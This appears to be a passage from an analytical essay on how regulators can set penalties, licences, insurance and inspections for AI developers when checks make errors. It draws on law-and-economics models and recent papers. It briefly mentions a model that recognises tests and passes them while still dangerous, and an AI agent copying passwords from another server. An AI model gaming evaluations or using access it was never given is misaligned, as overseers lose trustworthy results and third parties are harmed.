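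The required ratio rises steeply as care takes up more of a developer's profit. If care costs half of gross profit, *d* has to be at least twice *a*, and if it costs four fifths, at least five times *a*. A small company that earns $25 million and has to spend the same $20 million on safety work would only just break even under the fairly accurate regulators, whereas the larger company would keep $75 million. A single penalty for the whole industry has to be large enough to deter the developers with the most to gain from carelessness, so careful developers with lower costs lose more to false alarms than the formula above suggests.

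These results assume that developers are risk-neutral. With rare checks, the careful developer has a 1% chance of losing $500 million, and with frequent checks a 10% chance of losing $50 million. The average loss is $5 million either way, but many companies would pay to avoid the risk of the larger one. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who obey a law often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing the law-abiding such risks can justify a much lower fine. The results also assume that developers can pay the penalty, that they don't hide more when it rises, and that inspectors work equally hard whatever its size.

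### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Polinsky and Shavell note that governments can affect both kinds of error. When prosecutors have more resources, fewer violators escape. A higher standard of proof protects the innocent but presumably lets more of the guilty escape. The two improvements have the same effect on the penalty but affect careful developers differently.

Suppose the regulator with barely informative checks can either raise *d* from 12% to 17% or cut *a* from 10% to 5%. Either change widens the gap to seven percentage points and lowers the smallest sufficient penalty from $1,000 million to about $286 million. But careful developers still lose about $29 million each on average if the regulator raises *d*, and only about $14 million if it cuts *a*. Reducing false alarms is therefore better than raising *d* when most developers are careful and margins are thin.

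Regulators can also run several tests, and the outcome then depends heavily on how they combine the results. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor who checks whether a company has removed a person's data from an AI model at that person's request. The trained model keeps traces of the data even after the company deletes it from storage. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so companies use approximate methods known as *machine unlearning*. The auditor can only test for the remaining traces statistically, whereas they could search a database for the record itself. In the paper's setup, the auditor runs several independent tests. If the company fails any one of them, the auditor finds it in breach, fines it and orders it to remove the data properly.

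Penalizing developers for a single failed test catches more careless ones, but it also gives careful ones more chances to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer fails a given test 30% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time. Being careful still costs $20 million, and the regulator examines every developer.

| Rule for finding a breach | Careless developers found in breach (*d*) | Careful developers found in breach (*a*) | Ratio *d*/*a* | Smallest sufficient penalty | Careful developer's average loss |
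|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, failed | 30% | 5% | 6 | $80 million | $4 million |
| Five tests, at least one failed | 83% | 23% | 3.7 | $33 million | $7.5 million |
| Five tests, at least two failed | 47% | 2% | 21 | $45 million | $1 million |

The strictest rule allows the smallest penalty but costs careful developers the most. Requiring two failures calls for a somewhat larger penalty but cuts their losses to about $1 million. These figures hold only if the tests are independent, which is a demanding condition for evidence about AI developers. Five inspectors who read the same misleading document will probably all be misled, so their combined judgment is little better than that of one inspector.

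For machine unlearning, there is a mathematical limit on how well any test can do. Lin and colleagues measure how thoroughly the data has been removed by a number, ε. When ε is zero, the model is statistically the same as one that never saw the data, and larger values allow more traces. By definition, a model with a given ε can fail any test at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as often as a model that never saw the data, plus a small allowance. If *a* is the failure rate of the model that never saw the data, the ratio *d*/*a* for a company that chooses an ε of 0.2 can barely exceed 1.22, however good the auditor is. That is below the 1.25 needed in the example above.

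The limit matters little here, because a company whose model passes nearly every test has also removed nearly every trace of the data. It is more serious for safety work in general, because a model that recognises tests can pass them and still be dangerous.

### When care is a matter of degree

So far we have assumed that developers either do the required work or skip it. In practice, safety work comes in degrees, and laws often describe it in general terms, so a developer can't be sure how much an inspector will demand. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains why mistakes can then lead people to take too much care rather than too little.

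Schwartz gives the example of a driver who must keep to a "reasonable" speed without knowing what a judge will later consider reasonable. Even a sensible speed carries some risk of liability, which the driver can reduce by slowing down. But the chance of getting away with speeding encourages faster driving. Schwartz reports that, in the analysis by Calfee and Craswell and by Goetz, the incentive to be cautious is usually stronger unless judges' views vary a great deal. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that people will often take excessive precautions to lower the risk of being wrongly found liable.

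Two other scholars, Kahan and Grady, disagreed. Kahan imagined a cricket ground that needs a ten-foot fence, while every court mistakenly demands eleven feet. If an owner who builds ten feet is liable only for balls that the extra foot would have stopped, paying those damages costs less than adding the foot. The owner therefore builds the right fence despite the courts' mistake.

Fines for careless conduct don't usually have that limit. A developer that falls slightly short of an inspector's expectations could pay the whole penalty even if the missing work would have prevented nothing. A heavy penalty could therefore make some developers do more than the law intends, while others do nothing because false alarms make compliance look pointless. The extra effort might go into useful tests or into paperwork that makes the company look careful. If careless companies can produce the same paperwork,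 *d* falls as well as *a*.

Which effect is larger depends on how often and how badly regulators err. Schwartz thought the whole analysis was much less useful in practice because evidence was lacking on actual errors and on how people respond to them. That evidence is also lacking for AI developers.

### Paying developers to stay

Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986) proposes a way to keep careful firms from leaving the market. The state would raise the penalty enough to restore deterrence and pay a subsidy to everyone who takes part in the activity, to offset the penalties that some of them will wrongly be made to pay.

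With the barely informative checks, the state could set the penalty at $1,000 million and pay each developer $100 million, whether or not it had taken care. Because every developer receives the same subsidy, it doesn't change the difference in profit between care and carelessness. The subsidy covers the $100 million a careful developer expects to lose to false alarms, so the developer keeps $80 million, as it would under a regulator that never made mistakes. A subsidy of $20 million would be just enough to stop it closing. Neither subsidy would help if *d* equalled *a*, because carelessness would still save $20 million.

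The fines would cover the subsidies only if the state could collect them in full. If there were 100 developers, all careful, the regulator would wrongly fine about ten of them, collect $10 billion and spend $10 billion on subsidies. But a company with a gross profit of $100 million can pay a $1 billion fine only if it has large reserves, and taxpayers would have to cover whatever the state fails to collect.

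Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume for two reasons that the state cannot pay such subsidies. First, taxes distort people's decisions, so a dollar of subsidy costs society more than a dollar, and many other causes compete for the money. Second, subsidies would attract firms that change their business to claim them. With $100 million on offer to every AI developer, a company with no assets could train a trivial model, collect the money and go bankrupt if the regulator fined it. To keep such companies out, the government would have to evaluate each applicant, which is expensive and gives applicants a reason to seek influence. Telling real developers from nominal ones may well be easier than telling careful ones from careless ones, but it would add to the work of a regulator that already has trouble identifying the careless ones.

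The state could instead pay only developers with a clean record, but this would bring back the original problem, because 90% of careful developers and 88% of careless ones would qualify. Each dollar of reward would add two cents to the advantage of taking care, as each dollar of penalty does. Using rewards alone, the state would have to offer $1 billion per clean record.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose a different remedy. In their model, a court can see whether a firm took precautions but sometimes misjudges whether its design needed them. Large damages then discourage some firms with safe designs from operating. A regulator can reduce this risk by examining designs beforehand and limiting the later liability of those it judges safe, even if it also makes mistakes. Approved firms should be exempt from damages when the activity is valuable enough to society, and pay reduced damages when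 it is less valuable. This scheme resembles requiring two failed tests, since a firm pays in full only if both the regulator and the court think its design unsafe. The scheme helps only if the regulator's judgment is informative, which Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume.

They also assume that firms capture only part of the benefit that society gets from their work, so society loses when a firm stays out. People who think AI companies are moving too fast may not see every departure as a loss. But it matters which companies leave, because some penalties in the example above drive out a developer that insists on care while a careless one still profits.

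### Rules that a regulator can enforce

The conditions above concern how large a penalty should be. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which rules a regulator could enforce through any system of fees, licences or penalties. They assume that a provider (a company that offers an AI model) already knows how its model behaves and decides only whether to enter the market. The regulator can test the model but cannot inspect its internals.

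Each provider has an *evidence distribution*, meaning how often its model produces each possible test result. A rule classes each distribution as compliant or non-compliant. To enforce the rule, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences. Each licence caps the price the provider may charge for its service, and the cap depends on the provider's test results, up to a fixed maximum. Ideally, every compliant provider can find a licence that earns back more than the fee on average, and no non-compliant provider can. Singh and colleagues call this a *perfect market outcome*. They note that the regulator could use penalties instead of licences. It would give each provider an initial credit and set the penalties so that a non-compliant provider expects to lose at least that much.

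They prove that such a system exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. A set is *convex* if every mixture of two of its members also belongs to it, and *closed* if it includes its own boundary. For example, a rule with a 70% accuracy threshold must count exactly 70% as a failure.

The reason for convexity is that the expected income from a mixture is the average of the expected incomes from its parts. Say the entry fee is 15 and two failing models each have an expected income of at most 15 under any licence on the menu. A provider that splits its customers' questions evenly between them also has an expected income of at most 15. Any menu that keeps out both failing models therefore keeps out the mixture. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant, the regulator has turned away a provider it was supposed to admit. If the regulator adds a licence that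 makes the mixture profitable, at least one of the failing models is profitable under that licence too.

The other half of the proof uses geometry. When the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a straight boundary can separate it from any compliant distribution outside it. The boundary assigns a value to each test result, and rescaling these values gives the prices in a licence. The compliant provider can expect to earn more from that licence than its fee, but no provider in the non-compliant set can.

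### Why checklists cause trouble

Most AI laws impose several requirements, and a provider that fails any one of them is non-compliant. The failures of each requirement may form a convex set, but the union of these sets usually isn't convex.

Suppose a model must correctly answer more than 70% of the English questions and more than 70% of the Spanish questions on a test. One model scores 95% in English and 55% in Spanish, and another scores the reverse. Both fail. A provider that picks one of them at random for each question scores 75% in both languages and passes, although it has improved neither model.

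Singh and colleagues suggest two ways round this, but both have drawbacks. The regulator could also prohibit every mixture of failing models. In the example, it would have to require an average above 85% across the two languages, because a model with 100% in one language and 70% in the other still fails. That would exclude a provider with 80% in both, even though it meets both requirements. Alternatively, the regulator could replace the checklist with a single measure that gives a convex set, such as average accuracy. But if it required an average above 70%, both failing models would get in, because they average 75%.

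The same difficulty affects rules about the group for which a model performs worst, and some rules about fairness between groups. Rules that limit a single average are easier to enforce.

The difficulty is more serious when a licence has few test results to consider together. In Singh and colleagues' main examples, a piece of evidence is a model's error on a single test case, and the argument about averages applies to licences that pay for each such piece. A regulator with 1,000 answers in each language could see that a provider scores about 75% in both, which neither failing model would do, and could offer a licence that pays only for that combined result. A provider that instead picked one of the failing models at random and used it for the whole test would fail like that model. With enough testing, a regulator can therefore enforce the two-language checklist fairly well for providers that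 are comfortably above both limits.

Extensive testing doesn't settle whether a mixture should pass. Customers of the two-language provider get correct answers 75% of the time in each language, which may be all the legislature intended. Mixing is more worrying for dangerous requests. If one model refuses to help with cyberattacks but helps with weapons, and another does the reverse, a user can repeat either request until the model that helps with it answers. A legislature that objects to this has to write the rule so that mixtures of failing models also fail.

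### Licences in practice

Singh and colleagues show that a regulator can build licences from ordinary statistical tests. For example, if the entry fee is 15, the maximum licence value is 250, and non-compliant providers pass the test at most 6% of the time, their expected income is at most 15, which only covers the fee. A compliant provider that passes half the time has an expected income of 125. The regulator presumes that a provider is non-compliant, and the provider pays the fee for a chance to show otherwise.

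When results arrive over time, the licence can work like a series of bets. Its value starts at the entry fee, rises when a result is better than the required standard and falls when a result is worse. The provider chooses how much to stake. A compliant provider can expect to gain from these bets if there are enough results, but a non-compliant provider never can.

Their three experiments test parts of this theory. The first is a calculation with three possible outcomes. The regulator prohibits three distributions, which give the outcomes probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in different orders. A provider that mixes them equally gets each outcome a third of the time. When the regulator tested only against the three prohibited distributions, it licensed the mixture, because the mixture differed statistically from each of them. Entry became unprofitable when the regulator also prohibited every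 mixture of the three.

The second experiment used bird photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model trained in the usual way tends to judge the bird by the background. The researchers treated this model as non-compliant and a second model, trained to do well on every group of pictures, as compliant. They used 300 pictures to set up the test. After that, the compliant model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the other model could not recover its fee of 15. Nearly all the difference came from the hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

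This is useful for inspectors to know, because they could examine thousands of routine cases without learning which developer took care. But the experiment made the regulator's task fairly easy, because the researchers defined the prohibited set using the non-compliant model itself, mixed with a model that guesses at random. A real regulator would rarely know in advance what a careless developer's results look like.

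In the third experiment, simulated providers made favourable predictions for 10% of one group and a larger share of another. The rule allowed a difference of less than 60 percentage points. Betting licences kept out providers that broke the rule, without the regulator having to list every prohibited distribution. They also discouraged some providers that only just complied, because the test statistic overstated the difference between the groups. Compliant providers began to enter when the difference fell to about 45 points. No real company took part in any of the experiments. The theory also assumes that providers know how their models will perform and stay out whenever they expect a loss.

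### Care that leaves no trace

Singh and colleagues' rules apply to results that a regulator can observe from outside, and the researchers treat rules about a model's internal properties as unenforceable with only that access. If a careful developer's model and a careless developer's model produce the same distribution of evidence, any rule based on that evidence must admit both or exclude both. A regulator can use the theorem to check whether it could enforce a standard for test results, but not to reward safety work that doesn't affect those results.

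Much of the safety work described earlier could fall into this category. For example, having a team ready to respond to incidents may not change how the model performs on a test. Unless inspectors can see such work in the developer's internal records, they can't tell whether to penalize the developer for neglecting it.

Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar problem with scrubbers, devices that remove pollutants from a factory's exhaust. An inspector can easily check whether a factory has a scrubber but may not be able to tell how carefully the owner cleans it. A rule about conduct might therefore cover only installation, leaving the owner too little reason to clean the scrubber. An owner who has to pay for all the damage from pollution, whatever the cause, has a reason to install the scrubber and clean it.

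An AI developer that had to pay for any harm its models caused would likewise have a reason to do safety work that no inspector could see. The regulator would not need to judge the developer's conduct, but it would have to learn of the harm and trace it to the right developer, and the developer would have to be able to pay.

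## What very large penalties do

Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if no one can show it was careless. Accidents distinguish careless developers from careful ones fairly well, but they are rare, so the penalty for each one has to be very large. Such large penalties change how developers, courts and insurers behave, and the calculations so far don't account for these changes.

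### Rare accidents

Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. Over ten years, the careless developer has a 9.6% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), and the careful one has a 1.0% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>).

If every accident is discovered and a developer pays at most once, these two figures replace *d* and *a*, and *q* is 100%. The ratio *d*/*a* is almost 10, about twice that of the fairly accurate inspectors in the earlier example, but the difference between *d* and *a* is only 8.6 percentage points. If care costs $20 million over the decade, the smallest penalty that makes it worthwhile is $20 million divided by 0.0857, or about $233 million.

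For a developer that can pay, this is a good rule. A careful developer loses only about $2.3 million on average, and nobody has to inspect its records. If investigators could trace only half of all accidents to the company responsible, the penalty would have to double.

A developer worth $100 million cannot pay a $233 million penalty. It can lose at most $100 million, so taking care saves it an expected $8.6 million (8.6% of $100 million) but costs $20 million. It will therefore be careless. Raising the penalty to $10 billion would make no difference, because the state still couldn't collect more than $100 million.

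### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people and firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In the simplest version of the model, such a party chooses its level of care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*,

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *y* is the party's assets. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, where *h* is the harm. When *y* is far below *h*, the party takes no care at all. Its care then increases with its assets, and reaches the right level only when it could pay for the whole harm.

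Limited assets also encourage parties to take on risky activities in the first place. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant even though an accident could cause billions in losses.

The problem is milder under a *negligence rule*, which makes a party pay only if it took too little care. A careful developer then escapes liability, whereas under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely to pay. In the example above, the smallest sufficient penalty falls from $233 million to $209 million. The drop is small because careful developers in the example seldom have accidents anyway. If care only halved the yearly accident rate, the penalty would fall from about $428 million to $209 million. But a court can apply a negligence rule only if it can tell whether the developer took care, and strict liability was meant to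 avoid that judgment.

Economists have often used the same terms for injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are not caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two. The distinction matters because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught, but only until it reaches the value of the firm's assets.

The largest AI companies could easily pay $233 million. But if every sum in the example were a thousand times larger, a company worth $100 billion would face a penalty of $233 billion and behave the same way as the company in the example. Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on how its assets compare with the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A penalty that deters a rich company may do little to deter a start-up with a similar model.

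Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that parties can also shield their assets from liability. A developer might, for example, put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little. Heavier penalties give it more reason to do this, so a larger penalty on paper could even reduce the amount the state can collect.

In his earlier article, Shavell considers several remedies besides insurance. The state could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some firms that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident may be so unlikely that the expected damage is only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 to operate may not have $2 million. The state could also extend liability to a parent company or another party with money at stake and some control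 over the risk. Or it could prosecute individuals, who may fear prison even if their company has nothing left to lose. Polinsky and Shavell add that a company can punish its staff only through pay and dismissal, so the threat of prison may restrain employees when the company's threats would not.

### Compulsory insurance

Developers with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses they would not otherwise have to bear. The state can make insurance a condition of doing business.

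Suppose the same developer, worth $100 million, could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and the law requires it to insure for the full amount. If insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, a careful developer pays about $10 million in premiums over the decade and a careless one about $96 million. Care still costs $20 million but now saves $86 million, so the developer takes care even though it could never have paid for the accident itself.

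This works only if the insurer can tell which developers are careful. If it cannot, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same. A fully insured developer then gains nothing by taking care, so the insurer will expect carelessness and charge everyone $96 million. In that case, insurance can reduce care. If care cost only $5 million, an uninsured developer would choose it because it would protect $8.6 million of the developer's own money on average, but a fully insured developer would not. Shavell also concludes that, in general, compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe care, and to no care when they cannot.

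Partial cover can also weaken the incentive to take care, because paying the premium leaves the insured person with less to lose. In an example from Shavell's later article, a person with $200,000 could be liable for $1 million, so an accident would bankrupt them even with $500,000 of cover. If the premium is $30,000, they have only $170,000 left to lose and will take slightly less care. A minimum-asset rule doesn't have this effect on the firms it admits, and Shavell finds that it may be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care.

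He also expects such requirements to do more harm than good when the only victims are a firm's own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay more for a safer product. That argument is weak for AI because users know little about how careful a developer has been, and many potential victims of an AI accident aren't customers.

Compulsory insurance therefore moves the task of recognising careful developers from the regulator to the insurer. Insurers have some advantages, because they can refuse cover, make it conditional on an inspection, and leave part of each loss with the developer. They also lose money if they misjudge a risk. But they can learn very little from past claims, because ten careless developers with the accident rate above would together have about one accident in ten years. Insurers would have to rely on much the same documents, tests and visits as a regulator.

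*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how insurers have behaved. Some have audited their clients' risk management and paid for safety research. Others have priced risks too low to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. The first kind of insurer would raise *d*, and the second would lower it. Trout thinks insurance could make leading AI developers safer, but only under a carefully designed law, which should cover catastrophic rather than routine risks, encourage a specialised insurer that the developers might own jointly, and prohibit a company from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

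Insurance also works better for damages than for fines. Shavell notes that American insurance contracts may be void if they cover the consequences of conduct that violates public policy.

### Useful work that never starts

When checks barely distinguish careful developers from careless ones, large penalties can make careful developers shut down, as in the earlier example. They can also stop a project before anyone knows whether it would have been harmful. Immordino and Polo (2008), in *Judicial Errors and Innovative Activity*, model a firm that first decides whether to pay for research. If the research succeeds, the firm learns whether the new product would harm society and then decides whether to release it.

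Suppose the research costs $10 million and always yields a product that would earn $50 million. The product has an even chance of being harmful. The regulator finds a breach in 60% of harmful products and, by mistake, in 20% of harmless ones. With a fine of $100 million, the firm would shelve a harmful product, because the expected fines of $60 million exceed the earnings. A harmless product would bring in $30 million after expected fines. The research is therefore worth $15 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the firm goes ahead.

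If the fine rises to $200 million, a harmless product brings in only $10 million after expected fines. The research is then worth $5 million, half what it costs, so the firm doesn't start it. The higher fine doesn't keep any more harmful products off the market, because the firm would have shelved a harmful product even with the lower fine.

In this model, false alarms discourage research and missed violations encourage it, whereas the usual result is that both errors weaken deterrence. Immordino and Polo conclude that a government should not enforce at all when it expects the new products to benefit society on average. When it expects them to do harm, fines should not fall as expected losses rise, and the regulator should concentrate on reducing missed violations. In some cases it should not try to become more accurate at all, because its false alarms discourage research that is expected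 to do harm.

The policy advice drawn from the model therefore depends on whether AI development is beneficial on balance, and people who disagree about that will reach opposite conclusions. In the model, the firm can decide whether to do the research and whether to release the result, but it can't make its product safer. The model is therefore a better guide to how much innovation penalties prevent than to how much care they encourage.

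Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study developers racing for a large prize. Those that skip safety work save money and move faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the prize is large, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster a careless developer moves. If it moves 1.5 times as fast, there are three cases:

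- Above a risk of about 78%, developers choose safety without any penalty.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would be better off as a group if everyone were careful, but competition makes them careless.
- Below about 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk.

Careful developers in the model can punish careless ones, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, which slows both sides down. A severe enough punishment can give careful developers the advantage throughout the middle range of risk. But if it slows the punisher only a little and the other side a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is low and speed is worth more. Rewards that help careful developers move faster avoid this problem.

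In this model, a disaster takes away the careless developer's own gains but harms nobody outside the race. If it also harmed the public, risk-taking would be worthwhile for society in fewer cases, and the argument against heavy punishment would be weaker.

A later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), proposes punishing only developers that break a promise. Before the race, two developers can agree to be careful. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but rivals that are careful only under an agreement will then take risks too. A developer that agrees and then cuts corners is punished by its rival or by an outside body. In the short races the paper studies, this improved safety in the middle range without hindering low-risk innovation.

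The proposal depends on someone noticing the broken promise. In the model, the sanction follows as soon as the developer cuts corners, but real developers can break a promise without anyone noticing, or quietly rewrite it first, as several have done with their safety frameworks.

Strict rules can have a similar effect even when enforcement makes no mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because the businesses that benefit don't fully pay for it. A minimum standard raises spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy looks only at everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. A loss of profit that would justify relaxing a rule about chatbots might be acceptable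 if the rule prevented a catastrophe.

### More care than the law asks

An uncertain standard can also lead developers to take too much care. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) work out when this happens. In their model, taking more care always makes a finding against the defendant less likely.

Suppose a developer has already reached the level of care that is best for society. At that point, another $1 million of safety work prevents $1 million of expected harm, and $50 million of expected harm remains. A court would find the developer liable 40% of the time and make it pay for all the expected harm.

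The additional work reduces what the developer pays if it is found liable by $1 million, which is worth $0.4 million on average. It also makes the court less likely to find the developer liable. If that chance falls by two percentage points, this is worth another $1 million. The developer then gets back $1.4 million for every $1 million it spends, so it does more than is best for society. If the chance falls by only 0.2 points, the total benefit is $0.5 million, and the developer does too little.

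The usual advice is to divide the penalty by the chance of paying it, which here would multiply it by 2.5. Calfee and Craswell show that this multiplier is always too high under a rule of this kind. In the example, the correct multiplier is about 0.7 when the chance of paying falls by two points, so the court should reduce the damages. When the chance falls by 0.2 points, the correct multiplier is 2.

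They also consider a fixed fine, which is closer to most penalties for careless conduct. The right fine is the harm that a little more care would prevent, divided by the resulting fall in the chance of a fine. That is $50 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. No fine is large enough if more care doesn't affect the verdict, or if *d* equals *a*.

This is a good reply to the claim that wrongful penalties always discourage care. But it doesn't help developers that leave the market or never enter it. The model also assumes that the additional work makes the product safer rather than only adding paperwork.

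### Hiding the evidence

A careless developer can spend money on concealment instead of care. In a 1990 model by the economist Arun Malik, a higher fine makes it worth spending more to avoid detection, so the best fine may be lower than the highest possible one. James Andreoni argued in 1991 that judges and juries want to be more certain of guilt when the penalty is heavier, which makes a conviction less likely. Both arguments are mainly theoretical, and neither was about AI.

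These responses affect the gap between *d* and *a* differently. In the table, which uses invented figures, a regulator that examines every developer raises its penalty from $50 million to $200 million.

| Response to the higher penalty | Amount the developer pays | *d* | *a* | How much care improves a developer's prospects | Careful developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $50 million | 50% | 10% | $20 million | $5 million |
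| Nobody changes behaviour | $200 million | 50% | 10% | $80 million | $20 million |
| The developer can pay only half | $100 million | 50% | 10% | $40 million | $10 million |
| Careless developers hide more | $200 million | 15% | 10% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Courts demand more proof | $200 million | 20% | 1% | $38 million | $2 million |

Concealment does the most damage. Although the penalty is four times as large, developers have half as much reason to take care as before, and careful developers lose four times as much to false alarms. When courts demand more proof, more careless developers escape, but the higher standard protects careful ones. In that case, the larger penalty still increases the incentive to take care, though by much less than the legislature may have expected.

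Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests is a well-documented case of concealment. According to the notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between road and laboratory emissions by measuring exhaust during driving.

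Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted what it had done only after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges including obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

The law allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars in the notice. The case shows that a large company may cheat for years despite a very large potential penalty if it expects to pass the test. It doesn't show that heavy penalties caused the deception, since a company would have had reason to hide such software even from a regulator with much smaller fines.

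Very large penalties can also remove the reason to stop at a minor breach. Polinsky and Shavell call the incentive to choose a less harmful violation over a more harmful one *marginal deterrence*. If each gallon of waste does $100 of harm, a polluter should expect to pay $100 for dumping one gallon and $500 for dumping five. If the fine is the same for both, the polluter has no reason to stop at one. An AI developer that already faces the maximum penalty for skipping a test has little more to lose by falsifying the result. The regulator could work harder to detect falsification, or punish it more heavily if the penalty for skipping the test is below the maximum.

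### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Regulators can discourage concealment by fining developers less if they report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell developed this idea formally in 1994. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine is $100, so a violator will prefer to report itself if the fine for doing so is $99. Deterrence hardly changes, because violators still expect to pay almost as much.

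False alarms make the right discount harder to find. Suppose the regulator again examines one developer in ten, with *d* at 80% and *a* at 10%. Care costs $10 million, and the penalty is $150 million. A careless developer expects to pay $12 million, and a careful one expects to pay $11.5 million, including the cost of care. A fine of $11.8 million for self-reporting would work, because careless developers would rather report than wait for an inspection, but care would still be cheapest. If the fine were $11 million, some developers would skip the safety work and report themselves.

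Self-reporting has other advantages. The regulator spends less on investigations, and developers exchange a small risk of a huge fine for a smaller, predictable fine that they are more likely to be able to pay. Early reports can also limit the damage. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a toxic leak, which is easier to contain if the authorities hear of it quickly. Similarly, if an AI agent has copied passwords from someone else's server, an early report lets the owner change them sooner.

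The discount works only if developers would otherwise fear an inspection. If the regulator never catches anyone, the expected penalty is zero and nobody will pay even a small fine to avoid it. If *d* equals *a*, careful and careless developers expect the same penalty, so both would accept the same discount. Careful developers would then confess to violations they had not committed, and the regulator could not use confessions to identify who had taken care.

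Developers also can't report what they don't know. Polinsky and Shavell cite Jennifer Arlen, who warned in 1994 that companies may avoid monitoring their employees if finding and reporting a violation makes the company liable. A developer that faces a ruinous penalty for every incident has a similar reason not to search its records. Its staff may be less willing to speak up if their colleagues could lose their jobs as a result, although the strength of this effect among AI developers is unknown.

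A regulator could encourage searches like the one that uncovered the Medicare intrusion by reducing the penalty for incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly, and by separately penalising developers that don't keep or search their logs. An inspector would find it much easier to check whether the logs exist than whether the developer has disclosed everything in them.

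## How penalties change the regulator's effort

The calculations so far treat the inspection probability, *q*, as fixed, but an inspector decides how often to inspect, and the penalty can affect that decision. If a heavier penalty makes developers more careful, inspections find fewer breaches, and the inspector has less reason to pay for inspections. Some game theorists conclude that a heavier penalty does not change the number of violations.

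### The inspection game

In the simplest inspection game, the developer and the inspector each choose without seeing the other's choice. An inspection costs the inspector *k*. Catching a careless developer is worth *b* to the inspector, in money, reputation or anything else it values. For now, suppose that an inspection always exposes carelessness and never produces a false alarm. The table shows the developer's payoff relative to what it would earn by taking care.

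| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careless | Developer: *c* − *F*; inspector: *b* − *k* | Developer: *c*; inspector: 0 |
| Developer is careful | Developer: 0; inspector: −*k* | Developer: 0; inspector: 0 |

Suppose also that the penalty exceeds the cost of care and that catching a careless developer is worth more to the inspector than an inspection costs. Neither side can then settle on a single choice. If the inspector always inspected, every developer would take care and the inspections would waste money. If it never inspected, every developer would be careless and inspections would be worth their cost. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare this to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes and the kicker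 wants the opposite, so either player loses by being predictable.

In the game's only equilibrium, each side varies its choice just enough that the other gains nothing by changing its own. Let *v* be the share of developers that are careless. An inspection earns the inspector *v* × *b* on average and costs *k*, so the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when

*v* = *k*/*b*.

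Carelessness saves a developer *c* and costs it *q* × *F* on average, so the developer is indifferent when

*q* = *c*/*F*.

The violation rate therefore depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, and the inspection rate depends only on the developer's. Suppose care costs the developer $20 million, an inspection costs the inspector $5 million, and catching a violation is worth $25 million to the inspector.

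| Penalty | Inspection rate (*c*/*F*) | Violation rate (*k*/*b*) | Careless developers caught, out of 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| $1,000 million | 2% | 20% | 0.4 |

Violations don't fall because the inspector inspects less once developers take more care. If the legislature raises the penalty overnight while the inspector still inspects 20% of developers, a careless developer can expect to pay $200 million to save $20 million, so all developers take care. The inspector then spends $5 million on each inspection, finds nothing and cuts back. Once it inspects fewer than 2% of developers, carelessness is profitable again. Violations rise until one developer in five is careless, at which point inspections begin to pay for themselves.

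The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) that under a wide variety of conditions a more severe penalty doesn't affect crime in equilibrium and makes the police enforce the law less often. Spengler, who applies the inspection game to corruption, presents this as a limit on Becker's result, which holds when detection doesn't depend on what the two sides decide.

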